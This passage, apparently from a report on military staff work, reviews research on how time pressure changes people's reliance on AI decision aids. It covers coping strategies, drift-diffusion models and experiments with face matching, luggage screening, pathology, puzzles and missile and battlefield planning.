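When time is short, it is sensible for reviewers to filter, reading only the important information, as long as they know what is important. With AI advice, the software often influences that judgement. If it marks three rows of a 30-row table in red, a hurried captain will read only those three. If an unmarked row contains a wrong travel time that the software didn't flag as odd, the captain will miss it.

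Omission means skipping part of the material. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, trace the idea to Janis and Mann's book *Decision Making* (1977), which describes a shallower search for information. For example, an operations officer might read the first 12 pages of a 30-page order, run out of time and sign it. Unlike someone who filters, this officer hasn't decided what matters most and has skipped whatever came last. If the refuelling plan is always in the final annex, tired officers will regularly leave it unread.

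Hurried people also fall back on familiar methods. Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people who had learned one way to solve a type of puzzle kept using it on puzzles with a simpler solution. Betsch, Haberstroh, Molter and Glöckner found in 2004 that time pressure makes people more likely to choose by habit. A captain who has planned ten marches on German roads at 30 kilometres an hour may use that speed for the tracks too, and so make the same mistake as the software without having looked at its answer.

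Habit can increase or reduce reliance on AI advice. When time is short, an officer who learned to plan with a map and a table will go back to them and leave the software alone, while one who has clicked "accept" 40 times this week will click it again. Two officers in the same headquarters, with the same deadline and software, could respond in opposite ways because they trained differently.

None of these responses is always a mistake. Payne and colleagues also simulated ten decision rules. The most thorough rule scores every option on every attribute, weights the scores by importance and adds them up. It was the most accurate with enough time, but several simpler rules did better under severe time limits, partly because a thorough procedure is no use half finished. One of the simpler rules discards every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then repeats this with the next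 attribute. A reviewer with ten strike plans and a few minutes could first discard every plan whose weapon cannot work in the forecast weather, then every plan without enough fuel. The weather check would catch the infrared sensor in cloud, which a quick look at each whole plan could easily miss.

Laboratory studies leave out some of what people do at work. Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced managers and other professionals to recall a recent decision under time pressure and say how much they had used each of 37 ways of adapting. The answers fell into six groups: filtering, working faster, relying on intuition, working longer, involving others, and ignoring or renegotiating the deadline. Working longer and filtering scored highest, at 3.2 and 3.1 on a scale from one to five. Managers who used one response a lot tended to use the others a lot too.

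Working longer and involving others both allow more time per check, at least until the reviewers are too tired to benefit. The managers were least likely to ignore or renegotiate the deadline, with a score of 1.8. They may have thought this was impossible or may not have liked to ask, and the survey does not show which. A staff officer has even more reason not to ask, though a commander who set the deadline by habit might have agreed to move it.

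### A model of a hurried decision

The coping responses describe what people look at. Psychologists use evidence accumulation models to describe how people turn what they see into a choice. The best known is the drift-diffusion model.

We can picture a decision as a marker on a line, with the right answer at one end and the wrong answer at the other. Each piece of evidence moves the marker a little. On average it moves towards the right answer, at a speed called the drift, but each step also includes a random push in either direction, called noise. The person decides when the marker reaches either end. The ends are called thresholds, and the distance between them represents caution. If they are far apart, the person needs a lot of evidence, takes longer and rarely reaches the wrong one.

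Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, cite a large body of research in which time pressure moved the thresholds closer together and left the drift unchanged. People in a hurry understand the evidence as well as before but decide on less of it. This makes their choices less consistent without pushing them all in one direction. Dror, Busemeyer and Basola used the same family of models to predict that people in a hurry would gamble more often when the risk is high and less often when it is low.

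In the model, advice can shift the starting point. Without advice, the marker starts halfway between the thresholds. If an officer has just seen the machine's answer, the marker starts nearer the threshold for that answer, so the officer needs less evidence to choose it.

A worked example shows how the two effects combine. When the noise is 1, the chance of an error is

(e^(−2vx) − e^(−2va)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

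where v is the drift, a is the distance between the thresholds and x is the distance from the wrong answer to the starting point. Suppose the drift is 1 and the thresholds are 2 apart. An officer without advice starts in the middle and is wrong 12 percent of the time. Wrong advice moves the start from 50 percent to 30 percent of the way to the correct answer, and errors rise to 29 percent.

When the distance between the thresholds is halved from 2 to 1, the average decision without advice takes less than a third as long, and errors rise to 27 percent. With wrong advice, errors rise to 48 percent. Haste therefore adds 15 points to an officer's errors without advice and 19 points with wrong advice. The part due to the advice grows only from 17 points to 21, so most of the added error is a general loss of accuracy.

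These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real staff, and they depend on an assumption about how advice works. In the example, the shift in the starting point shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 as the thresholds move closer. In Chen and Krajbich's simulations, the shift stays the same size. Advice could also slow the drift without moving the starting point, because an officer who has seen the wrong answer interprets later evidence in favour of that answer. The table shows what each assumption implies when the advice is wrong.

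| How the wrong advice acts | Errors without haste | Errors in haste | Part due to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 27% | none |
| Start moves to 30% of the way | 29% | 48% | grows from 17 to 21 points |
| Start moves by a fixed 0.4 | 29% | 79% | grows from 17 to 52 points |
| Drift falls by half | 27% | 38% | shrinks from 15 to 11 points |

Time pressure increases the number of errors in every row of the table, but the harm done by the advice grows a little, a lot or shrinks, depending on where the advice acts. Researchers therefore have to measure whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, because the theory alone is not enough to determine it.

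There is good evidence that people's initial leanings also matter when they make hurried choices about money. Chen and Krajbich had 102 people make 200 decisions about dividing money with a stranger, some within two seconds and some after waiting ten. Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. If it had only made them less consistent, both groups would have moved towards choosing each option half the time. However, these people already had their leanings before the experiment, whereas an officer gets a leaning from the AI's advice.

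In the same model, correct advice helps a hurried officer more than an unhurried one. If it moves the starting point from 50 to 70 percent of the way to the correct answer, errors fall from 27 to 13 percent with haste and from 12 to 4 percent without it. On these numbers, a hurried officer has good reason to give reasonably accurate AI advice more weight, because it reduces errors overall if it is right at least 60 percent of the time, compared with at least 69 percent for an unhurried officer.

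*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, fitted a drift-diffusion model to the decisions of people who took advice under time pressure. Seventy-four participants judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human adviser. Each participant worked both with enough time and under time pressure, and received advice that was right 60 percent of the time in some trials and 80 percent in others.

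Advice affected decisions mainly by shifting participants' starting point before they had weighed the evidence, as in the first example. Overall, the shift towards agreement was stronger under time pressure and for the better advice. But when participants had enough time, they started out leaning against the weaker AI advice. Time pressure reduced this aversion. It also increased agreement with the better human adviser, but did not make participants rely more on the better AI advice.

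So time pressure made these participants less suspicious of a poor machine without making them more willing to follow a good one. This may not have hurt them. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than a coin toss, so their bias against it was a mistake that time pressure partly corrected. The task was also a quick visual judgement in which nobody could open a source document, so the thesis is better evidence about people's first inclination to trust advice than about how a staff checks it.

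Other studies place an AI adviser's influence in a different part of the model. *A race to belief* (2025) asked 102 Colombian university students whether they would trust an AI or a human in 30 imagined situations. The students started almost neutral, and their preferences came from how fast evidence built up, in favour of the AI on factual questions and of humans on social ones. They were choosing between advisers rather than responding to a particular piece of advice, but the result is still a reason not to treat a shifted starting point as the only way a machine affects a decision.

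### Why haste can also reduce reliance

Accepting advice unread takes almost no time, but reading and weighing it does. A hurried person may save that time by ignoring the advice.

Suppose the captain has five minutes before the order goes out. Working out the travel time from the map takes four minutes and reading the software's account of its route takes three, so there is only time for one. A captain who trusts the map will do the calculation and never look at the software's figure, whether it is right or wrong.

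The rule for checks also applies to advice. Suppose a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, and a ten-page threat assessment takes ten minutes to read and raises the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points. Reading it prevents an average of 20 units of harm, or 2 per minute. If losing a minute does more than 2 units of harm, a well-informed officer would decide without reading it.

People may take longer to weigh advice from a machine than advice from a person. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed participants X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, supposedly from an AI or from other people. In the first experiment, the 46 participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice than to human advice, but the source made no clear difference to how often they agreed with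 it. In the best-fitting model, the delay came from a higher threshold, meaning that participants needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. A second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists, had the same main result.

An extra ninety milliseconds makes no practical difference to a staff, but if officers are similarly cautious with a long assessment, the extra care could take minutes. Under a tight deadline, they would have to give up either the caution or the assessment. The timing of the advice also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in a hurry worked faster when the advice came first than when it came after they had formed their own answer.

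Whether the officer relies on the software then depends a lot on the default. An officer who does nothing will use the software's travel time if it is already in the draft order, but will go without it if getting the figure means opening another window and asking. In a study by Boussemart and colleagues, participants planning missile strikes had to call up the automated solution themselves. They did so more often under time pressure, yet several said afterwards that they should have used it when their orders changed, but had been "under too much pressure to think straight".

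## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and reliance

Time pressure can make people rely more on a machine's advice or less, and experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger. The experiments covered here used civilian participants and mostly civilian tasks, such as finding weapons in X-rays of luggage, comparing faces or estimating how much of a tissue sample is tumour. These tasks are very different from preparing a brigade order, but they let researchers study hundreds of decisions with known right answers, which no headquarters can provide. The results conflict, partly because researchers use the word "reliance" for different measures.

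### What the experiments count

The simplest measure of reliance is the rate of agreement, meaning the share of final answers that match the machine's. This rate is hard to interpret because people can agree with the machine without relying on it. For example, a captain might work out from the map that a march takes three hours, and the software might give the same answer.

Researchers can get round this by asking for people's own answer before showing them the advice. They can then count how often people switch. If the answer is a number, they can also calculate the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give as

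weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the captain first estimates three hours, sees that the software estimates two, and writes two and a half into the order, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the software gives 0, copying it gives 1, and reacting against it by writing three and a half gives −0.5. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that, on average, people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is usually rational if the advice is independent of their own estimate.

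The weight of advice is calculated the same way for good and bad advice, so some researchers look only at the cases where the machine was wrong. They may count how often people gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one (overturned correct judgements), or measure the share of the machine's wrong answers that people rejected (detected errors).

Agreement with the software and acceptance of its errors can move in opposite directions. Suppose an officer reviews 100 march tables produced by software, ten of which are wrong. With enough time, the officer overrules six of the wrong tables and two correct ones. In a hurry, the officer overrules only three of the wrong tables and nine correct ones, in which the officer replaces a correct figure by mistake. Agreement falls from 92 percent to 88 percent, so by that measure the hurried officer relies on the software less, but the number of software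 errors that reach the order rises from four to seven.

Time pressure also increases errors among people without AI advice. To show that it increases reliance, researchers therefore have to find that it adds more errors when the advice is wrong than when there is no advice. In the first drift-diffusion example, time pressure raised an officer's error rate by 15 points without advice and by 19 points with wrong advice. Statisticians call this four-point difference an interaction between time and advice.

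An interaction between time pressure and AI advice in overall accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears that time pressure changes people's readiness to follow the advice. In a hypothetical experiment, the machine is always right, and people switch to its answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it, hurried or not. With enough time, they get 80 percent of cases right alone, disagree with the machine in 20 percent, switch in 10 percent and finish at 90 percent. In a hurry, they get 60 percent right alone, disagree in 40 percent, switch in 20 percent and finish at 80 percent. Time pressure doubles both the gain from advice and the rate of switching, but people are no readier to follow the machine when they disagree with it.

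### More reliance, or more to disagree about

The best-known evidence that time pressure increases reliance comes from the psychologist Stephen Rice and colleagues. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants depended on the aid more when they were hurried, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. Later researchers also cite an earlier experiment, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), as evidence that time pressure increases dependence.

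Time pressure improved performance with a good aid by reducing algorithm aversion. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises an experiment by Rice and Keller in which unhurried participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried participants followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less with easy targets, where people need less help.

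*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* reports on a 2010 experiment in which 72 students at New Mexico State University worked through two sessions with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Those who were hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule it. This habit was useful with such an accurate aid, but it would leave people worse off if they carried it over to a less reliable one.

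In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair of faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer, and then answered again, with no time limit for answering. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

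The system helped everyone, especially hurried participants. The averages in the paper imply a gain of about 15 percentage points for pairs shown for two seconds and about 12 points for pairs shown for ten. Participants also changed their answers more often when hurried, on 17.7 percent of trials compared with 14.8 percent.

However, their first answers were less accurate under time pressure (about 63 percent right, compared with about 68), so they had more occasions to disagree with the system. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Because the system was nearly always right, the share of wrong first answers is close to the share of disagreements. Dividing the changes by the wrong first answers therefore gives a rough rate at which people changed their answer when they disagreed with the system, which was 46 percent with ten seconds,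 49 with five and 48 with two. If the rate had stayed at 46 percent, the extra disagreements alone would have produced about three quarters of the extra changes. The paper's title is correct if reliance means how often people end up following the system, but it has much less support if reliance means how ready they are to follow it.

Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant increase. Still, wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 percent of its starting level after two seconds of viewing, and by 31 percent after ten. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, which left 258 answers per condition to compare, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

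Participants in this experiment could not check the system's verdicts because the faces were no longer visible. They had to weigh a fading memory against the system's known record, so following a wrong verdict was not over-reliance in the strict sense. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 92.3 percent, whereas the average final score was 78.9 percent. Overruling the system when it was right lowered scores more than following it when it was wrong. Participants also could not tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. When they had marked their answer as a guess, they switched in 30 percent of the trials where the system was right and 33 percent of those where it was wrong.

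### Where haste did not change the use of the aid

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments on a simulated luggage-screening task, in which participants searched cluttered X-ray images for a gun or a knife. They had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. The shorter time limit lowered performance with and without an aid when the advice came before participants inspected the image, but only for those working alone when the advice came afterward.

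Rosbach's team cites this work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Hua and colleagues, in their review of luggage-screening research, describe it as showing higher reliance under greater time pressure. Rieger and Manzey's own conclusions concern the quality of decisions, and their results fit more than one account of reliance. In the second experiment, hurried participants may have relied more on the aid because they had not seen the bag well, or they may have given it the same weight as before. Even with the same weight, the aid would limit the effect of haste. If it counts for half of a final judgement, only half of the harm that haste does to the person's own judgement carries over to the final one.

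A follow-up by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking more directly. Each bag's X-ray appeared in full for a fifth of a second and was then greyed out. To see any part of it again, participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse, so the computer recorded how much of the bag they had looked at. The 45 participants, all novices, had either five or ten seconds per bag. For half of the bags they also had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. In every 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

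In a baggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, participants with five seconds were right 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for those with ten. Most of the additional errors were missed weapons. The five-second group moved the viewing window faster but still uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon, so they declared bags safe on less evidence. The aid also led people to stop searching those bags sooner. Time pressure and the aid both reduced checking, but the researchers found no sign that either effect made the other stronger.

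They offer several reasons why their result differs from Rice's. Rice's participants worked under much greater time pressure, which may have left them little choice but to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was no better than the people using it. Participants were right 88.3 percent of the time alone and 86.3 percent with the aid, so relying on it more would not have helped them much.

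A more reliable aid may change this. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024) used a simulated medical search task. According to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure, and participants searched the X-rays less when they had both the aid and a tight time limit.

Professionals also search less when they are in a hurry. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, 93 regional airline pilots diagnosed problems in six scenarios by calling up information. Time pressure strongly reduced how much information they looked at and how often they were right, and conflicting information made this worse. It made no difference whether the first piece of information came from an automated system, although the researchers had expected it to. The pilots' confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy, which is a problem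 for any procedure that asks officers to check more when they feel unsure.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. People are poor at this and disagree with each other a lot. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

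The effect of haste depends on which of the published results one looks at:

| Measure | Without countdown | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's figure, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

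The AI made estimates more accurate, and the countdown made unaided estimates worse. The AI seemed to reduce the harm from haste, but this interaction was far from significant. Participants relied significantly more on the AI's figure under the countdown. The number of overturned judgements was the same with and without the countdown, although the errors in those cases were larger with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste affected the severity of automation bias but not its frequency.

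The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level one type of DNA test requires. They counted a judgement as overturned if the participant had been on the correct side alone but ended up on the wrong side with an AI that was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, which gives the study's headline figure of 7 percent. But most of the 560 estimates offered no opportunity for such an error, because the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. If there had been 100 opportunities, for example, the rate would have been 38 percent.

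The threshold also leaves out most of the AI's benefit. An estimate that improves from 70 percent to 55 when the true value is 50 doesn't count, because it doesn't cross the 25 percent line. Participants crossed that line to the AI's side only 67 times, and 38 of those moves were for the worse. By that measure the AI did more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

The severity result is uncertain. It compares two sets of 19 cases in which errors varied widely. The gap between the sets is 8.4 points, with a standard error of about six if the cases are treated as independent, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

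The rise in reliance from 0.49 to 0.55 is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The researchers used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1 and ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. Suppose someone first estimates 40 percent, ignores the AI's advice of 60, and happens to guess five points higher or lower the second time. Their score is 0.25 if they guess higher and 0.17 if they guess lower, an average of 0.21. If the second guess is ten points off instead, the average is 0.38. People who guess less consistently therefore seem to rely on the AI more. A countdown could well make repeated guesses less consistent, which might account for some of the rise.

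In their 2026 paper on the same data, Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model that does take direction into account, predicting each final estimate from the participant's own first estimate and the AI's. The AI's figure had almost as much influence as the participant's own, and its influence was greater with the countdown than without. This makes a real increase under time pressure more plausible, but the model has a related weakness. If haste makes first estimates noisier, they predict the final ones less well. Because the AI's figure is partly correct, the model can then give it some of the weight that the first estimates lose, even if nobody looks at it. The researchers warn that such weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser draw on the same information.

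Another analysis of the experiment examined confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that participants gave more weight to the AI when it repeated their own earlier mistake. The countdown seemed to weaken this preference while increasing reliance overall, so hurried experts were less selective about which advice they followed. Van Rossum's participants similarly became less suspicious of a weak AI adviser when they were hurried.

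Participants with more years in the field relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. If the same is true of officers, a junior captain on night duty would be more likely than the operations officer to accept a wrong figure from the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also doubt that their countdown resembled real work. Pathologists seldom face a ten-second limit on each sample. They have a pile of samples to finish by the end of the day, and can spend longer on the difficult ones if they hurry the others. A staff with 30 outputs to review in an hour can also divide its time this way, which a countdown on each image doesn't allow.

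### Puzzles that people could check

The clearest rise in reliance on wrong advice comes from an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose among five medicines. Two medicines would work, one better than the other. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, with a short explanation. The screen showed everything participants needed to check the recommendation.

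Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with each puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got advice at the start, advice after a first answer or no advice, chosen at random for each puzzle. A fourth group had no AI. Two clocks created time pressure, one for the whole session and one for a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second clock ran out, its numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

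In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. Over-reliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, over-reliance rose from 51 percent without the clocks to 56 percent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design may have hidden an effect, because people who had once worked against the clock kept working fast after it was gone, just as Rice's students had kept their hurried habits.

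The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people either clocks or no clocks for a single 20-minute session.

| Group | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Over-reliance without clocks | Over-reliance with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | n/a | n/a |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |
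| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 44% |

Over-reliance rose significantly, by 18 points, when the advice came with the puzzle. It rose by 8 points when people had to answer first and fell slightly in the mixed group.

Some of the 18-point rise may not be over-reliance in the strict sense. The falling score of the group without AI suggests that people in a hurry choose wrong and second-best medicines on their own, and sometimes these match what the AI would have recommended. Taking the second-best medicine can also be a sensible way to save time, because it earned half marks and was easy to verify. But the people who answered before seeing the advice had the same kinds of puzzles and clocks, and their rate rose less than half as much. Whether the advice came before or after people answered therefore probably accounts for much of the difference.

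People can over-rely on AI more and still do better work. Time pressure lowered the scores of people without AI by 15 points, but lowered the scores of people who saw the advice at once by only three. The latter accepted many more of the AI's poor answers, but they also got its good ones, and their score of 0.74 was still far higher than that of hurried people without AI. They took 41 seconds per puzzle, about as long as the people with no AI and 14 seconds less than the people who answered first. Showing the advice at once makes sense if the priority is speed, because the people who answered first scored only 0.02 higher, but asking for an answer first is better for limiting over-reliance.

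Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Those who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, with or without clocks. The researchers looked for a personality trait that would predict who would over-rely, but found only weak evidence of one.

### Why the results disagree

The later experiments differ in nearly everything that might matter.

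| Experiment | Time limits | Machine's accuracy | When the advice came | Reliance in haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage, Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 or 9 s | High or low | Before or after inspection | Performance fits more than one account |
| Luggage, Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 s | 85% | Before inspection | No sign of a change |
| Tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s or none | Accurate on about half the images | With the image | More weight on advice, no more overturned judgements |
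| Puzzles, second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s suggested, or none | Best answer 60% of the time | With the puzzle, or after a first answer | Large rise with the puzzle, small rise after |
| Faces, Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 s of viewing | 92.3% | After a first answer | More switching, mostly because of more disagreement |

Rieger and colleagues suspect that their time limit was too mild. How much a limit speeds people up is a better measure of its severity than the number of seconds, because tasks differ in how long they take. Two seconds is short for comparing faces, which usually takes people five or six, while a minute was short for the puzzles. In the puzzle experiments, people who saw the advice immediately worked 19 percent faster under time pressure in the first experiment and 46 percent faster in the second, and over-reliance rose significantly only in the second.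 This fits the idea that severity matters, but the luggage participants worked about a third faster with the shorter limit and showed no added dependence, so severity cannot be the whole explanation.

The machine's accuracy seems to matter mainly relative to the person's own. The luggage aid was no more accurate than its users, so they had no reason to rely on it more when hurried. In the puzzle and face-matching experiments, hurried people working alone did much worse than the machine, so it is reasonable for them to follow it more, though some will also follow it when it is wrong. But Rice's hurried participants relied more on the aid even in conditions where it was unreliable and relying on it hurt their performance. Perhaps they had not yet learned how unreliable it was, or had no time to do anything else.

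The order of the advice has the best direct support, because Swaroop and colleagues tested it within one experiment. Order should also matter because people who see the advice first can avoid solving the puzzle by accepting it, while those who already have an answer save no effort by switching and can finish fastest by keeping it.

The effect of time pressure on reliance depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered, saw advice and could then revise their answers. Giving them less time to look at the problem did not consistently increase reliance, but giving them less time to revise usually reduced it. Hua and colleagues shortened only the viewing time and did not limit the time for revision. Their participants were about equally willing to switch answers whatever the viewing time.

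Difficult tasks also make people follow machines more, as Tunstall and Rice's results with hard-to-find targets suggest. In the face experiment, participants switched to a correct verdict in 30 percent of the trials where they had been guessing and 7 percent of those where they had felt certain. An earlier version used different faces, which participants matched unexpectedly well without help, and produced no significant effects. Difficulty is hard to separate from time pressure, though, because having less time makes any task harder.

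Of these explanations, the order of the advice and the gap in performance between the machine and the hurried person account for most of the pattern. This is a judgement based on experiments with different tasks and measures, none of which varied all four factors together. Even experiments that did so would leave some of the disagreement, because Rosbach found both a rise in reliance and no change among the same 28 participants, depending on the measure.

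Staff work resembles the puzzles more than the other tasks in that people can check the AI's advice. A participant who doubted the AI's medicine could go through the rules, just as the captain can look up the speed table. Participants judging luggage or tissue samples could only look at the same picture again, and those judging faces could not do even that. Over-reliance increased most clearly in the puzzle experiment, which was also the only one in which people gave up a real check.

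The tasks also all differed from staff work in that the advice was very short: a coloured circle, a percentage, the word "same" or "different", or a medicine with a line of explanation. Participants could take it in at a glance, so ignoring it saved them hardly any time, whereas an officer can save ten minutes by not reading a ten-page assessment from a language model. The experiments are therefore better suited to detecting whether time pressure makes people accept advice than whether it makes them leave advice unread.

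## Experiments with military tasks and military participants

Experiments on military tasks resemble headquarters work more closely than experiments with luggage or tissue samples do. But there are few of them, most are small, and several used students instead of officers. They also measure different things. Some count how often people ask the machine for help, others count how often people accept its mistakes, and a few record only what people decide or how responsible they feel.

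### Replanning a missile strike in 90 seconds

At MIT, Boussemart and colleagues had people match Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to a list of prepared missions. Each mission needed a missile with the right navigation equipment and warhead, and there were fewer missiles than missions. A good plan covered the most important missions, used missiles that were likely to hit, and drew on ships due back in port soon.

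Participants could build the plan by hand or have the software produce one. The software never gave a mission the wrong kind of missile, but its plans were usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants so in advance.

The team recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, but lost two participants' data to software faults. The remaining 16 each worked through two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes to finish the plan. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the priority ranking of the missions, and participants had 90 seconds to rebuild the plan.

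The odds of using the software doubled in the hurried scenario, with a 95 percent interval from 1.16 to 3.42 times. If half of the participants would use it at least once when they had enough time (odds of one to one), doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds. The interval for that share runs from 54 to 77 percent, so the true increase could be trivial or large.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure. In the calm scenario, participants made one plan and refined it. In the hurried one, new orders reversed the priorities and made the first plan unusable, so everyone had to make a second. Someone who always asks the software for a first draft would therefore use it once in the calm scenario and twice in the hurried one, without relying on it any more. The researchers did show that behaviour was similar in both scenarios until the orders changed, so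 one was not simply harder than the other. To isolate the effect of time pressure, they would have had to reverse the priorities in both scenarios and vary only the time left afterwards.

Calling the software also does not amount to over-reliance. Its plans always followed the rules on warheads and navigation, so the worst a participant could get by accepting one unread was a mediocre plan.

Overall performance did not measurably fall in the hurried scenario. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure was too mild, or that heavier use of the software made up for it. With 16 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real drop. Participants worked in much the same way in the hurried scenario. Three recurring sequences of mouse actions covered about 85 percent of what they did, and none became clearly more or less common under pressure.

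In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had refused to use the software because they did not know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand. Most of them said that learning to use it was not worth the effort. They seemed to have the most trouble when the orders changed, because they had been searching for the best plan and had to start over.

One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer who had long designed flight plans with a computer's help, accepted the software's plan as "good enough". The change of orders barely disturbed users like him, who could produce a new plan at once. A participant who also said he trusted the algorithm got the best score in the hurried scenario. After the new orders arrived, he had it make a new plan and then reassigned two missiles.

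One person's score is weak evidence, but his method makes sense. He relied on the software for the part of the task it could not get wrong and spent his remaining seconds on the part it did badly. This approach would be dangerous if the software sometimes picked the wrong warhead, because he would have needed those seconds to look for invalid matches.

### A list or a recommendation

The form of the advice affects how much harm its errors do. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that tested this on a simulated battlefield. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly battalions and artillery. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

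The participants had help from four versions of the software. The first listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, along with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three recommended pairings. One ranked every pairing, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. The software was right 80 percent of the time in some conditions and 60 percent in others.

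Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and the single best choice helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. It fell more with the software that was right 80 percent of the time than with the software that was right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people who rarely see errors stop expecting them. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury in 1990 also found that imperfect advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation than when it only described the target.

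Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference by how much work is left to the participant. Someone given a plain list must work out what each option is worth, and may notice along the way that the obvious one isn't the best. Someone given a recommendation can skip that work. Yet wrong advice still hurt performance when participants could see every pairing ranked, apparently just because the wrong one was at the top. That is discouraging for battle managers who have to work from the top of a list of hundreds of machine-made plans, as in the Air Force's DASH experiments.

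Rovira and her co-authors varied the kind of advice and its reliability but not the deadline, so their results cannot show how time pressure affects a reviewer. They do suggest that time pressure could increase over-reliance by influencing which software a headquarters buys. A headquarters that wants faster decisions has good reason to buy software that names the best option, because people decide faster with it. But people are worst at catching mistakes in this form of advice, so officers would accept more wrong advice even if they were as careful as before.

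### Accepting or rejecting advice about drones

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, varied the time allowed for each decision. Participants managed a group of uninhabited vehicles and had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best one for each mission by accepting or rejecting the software's advice.

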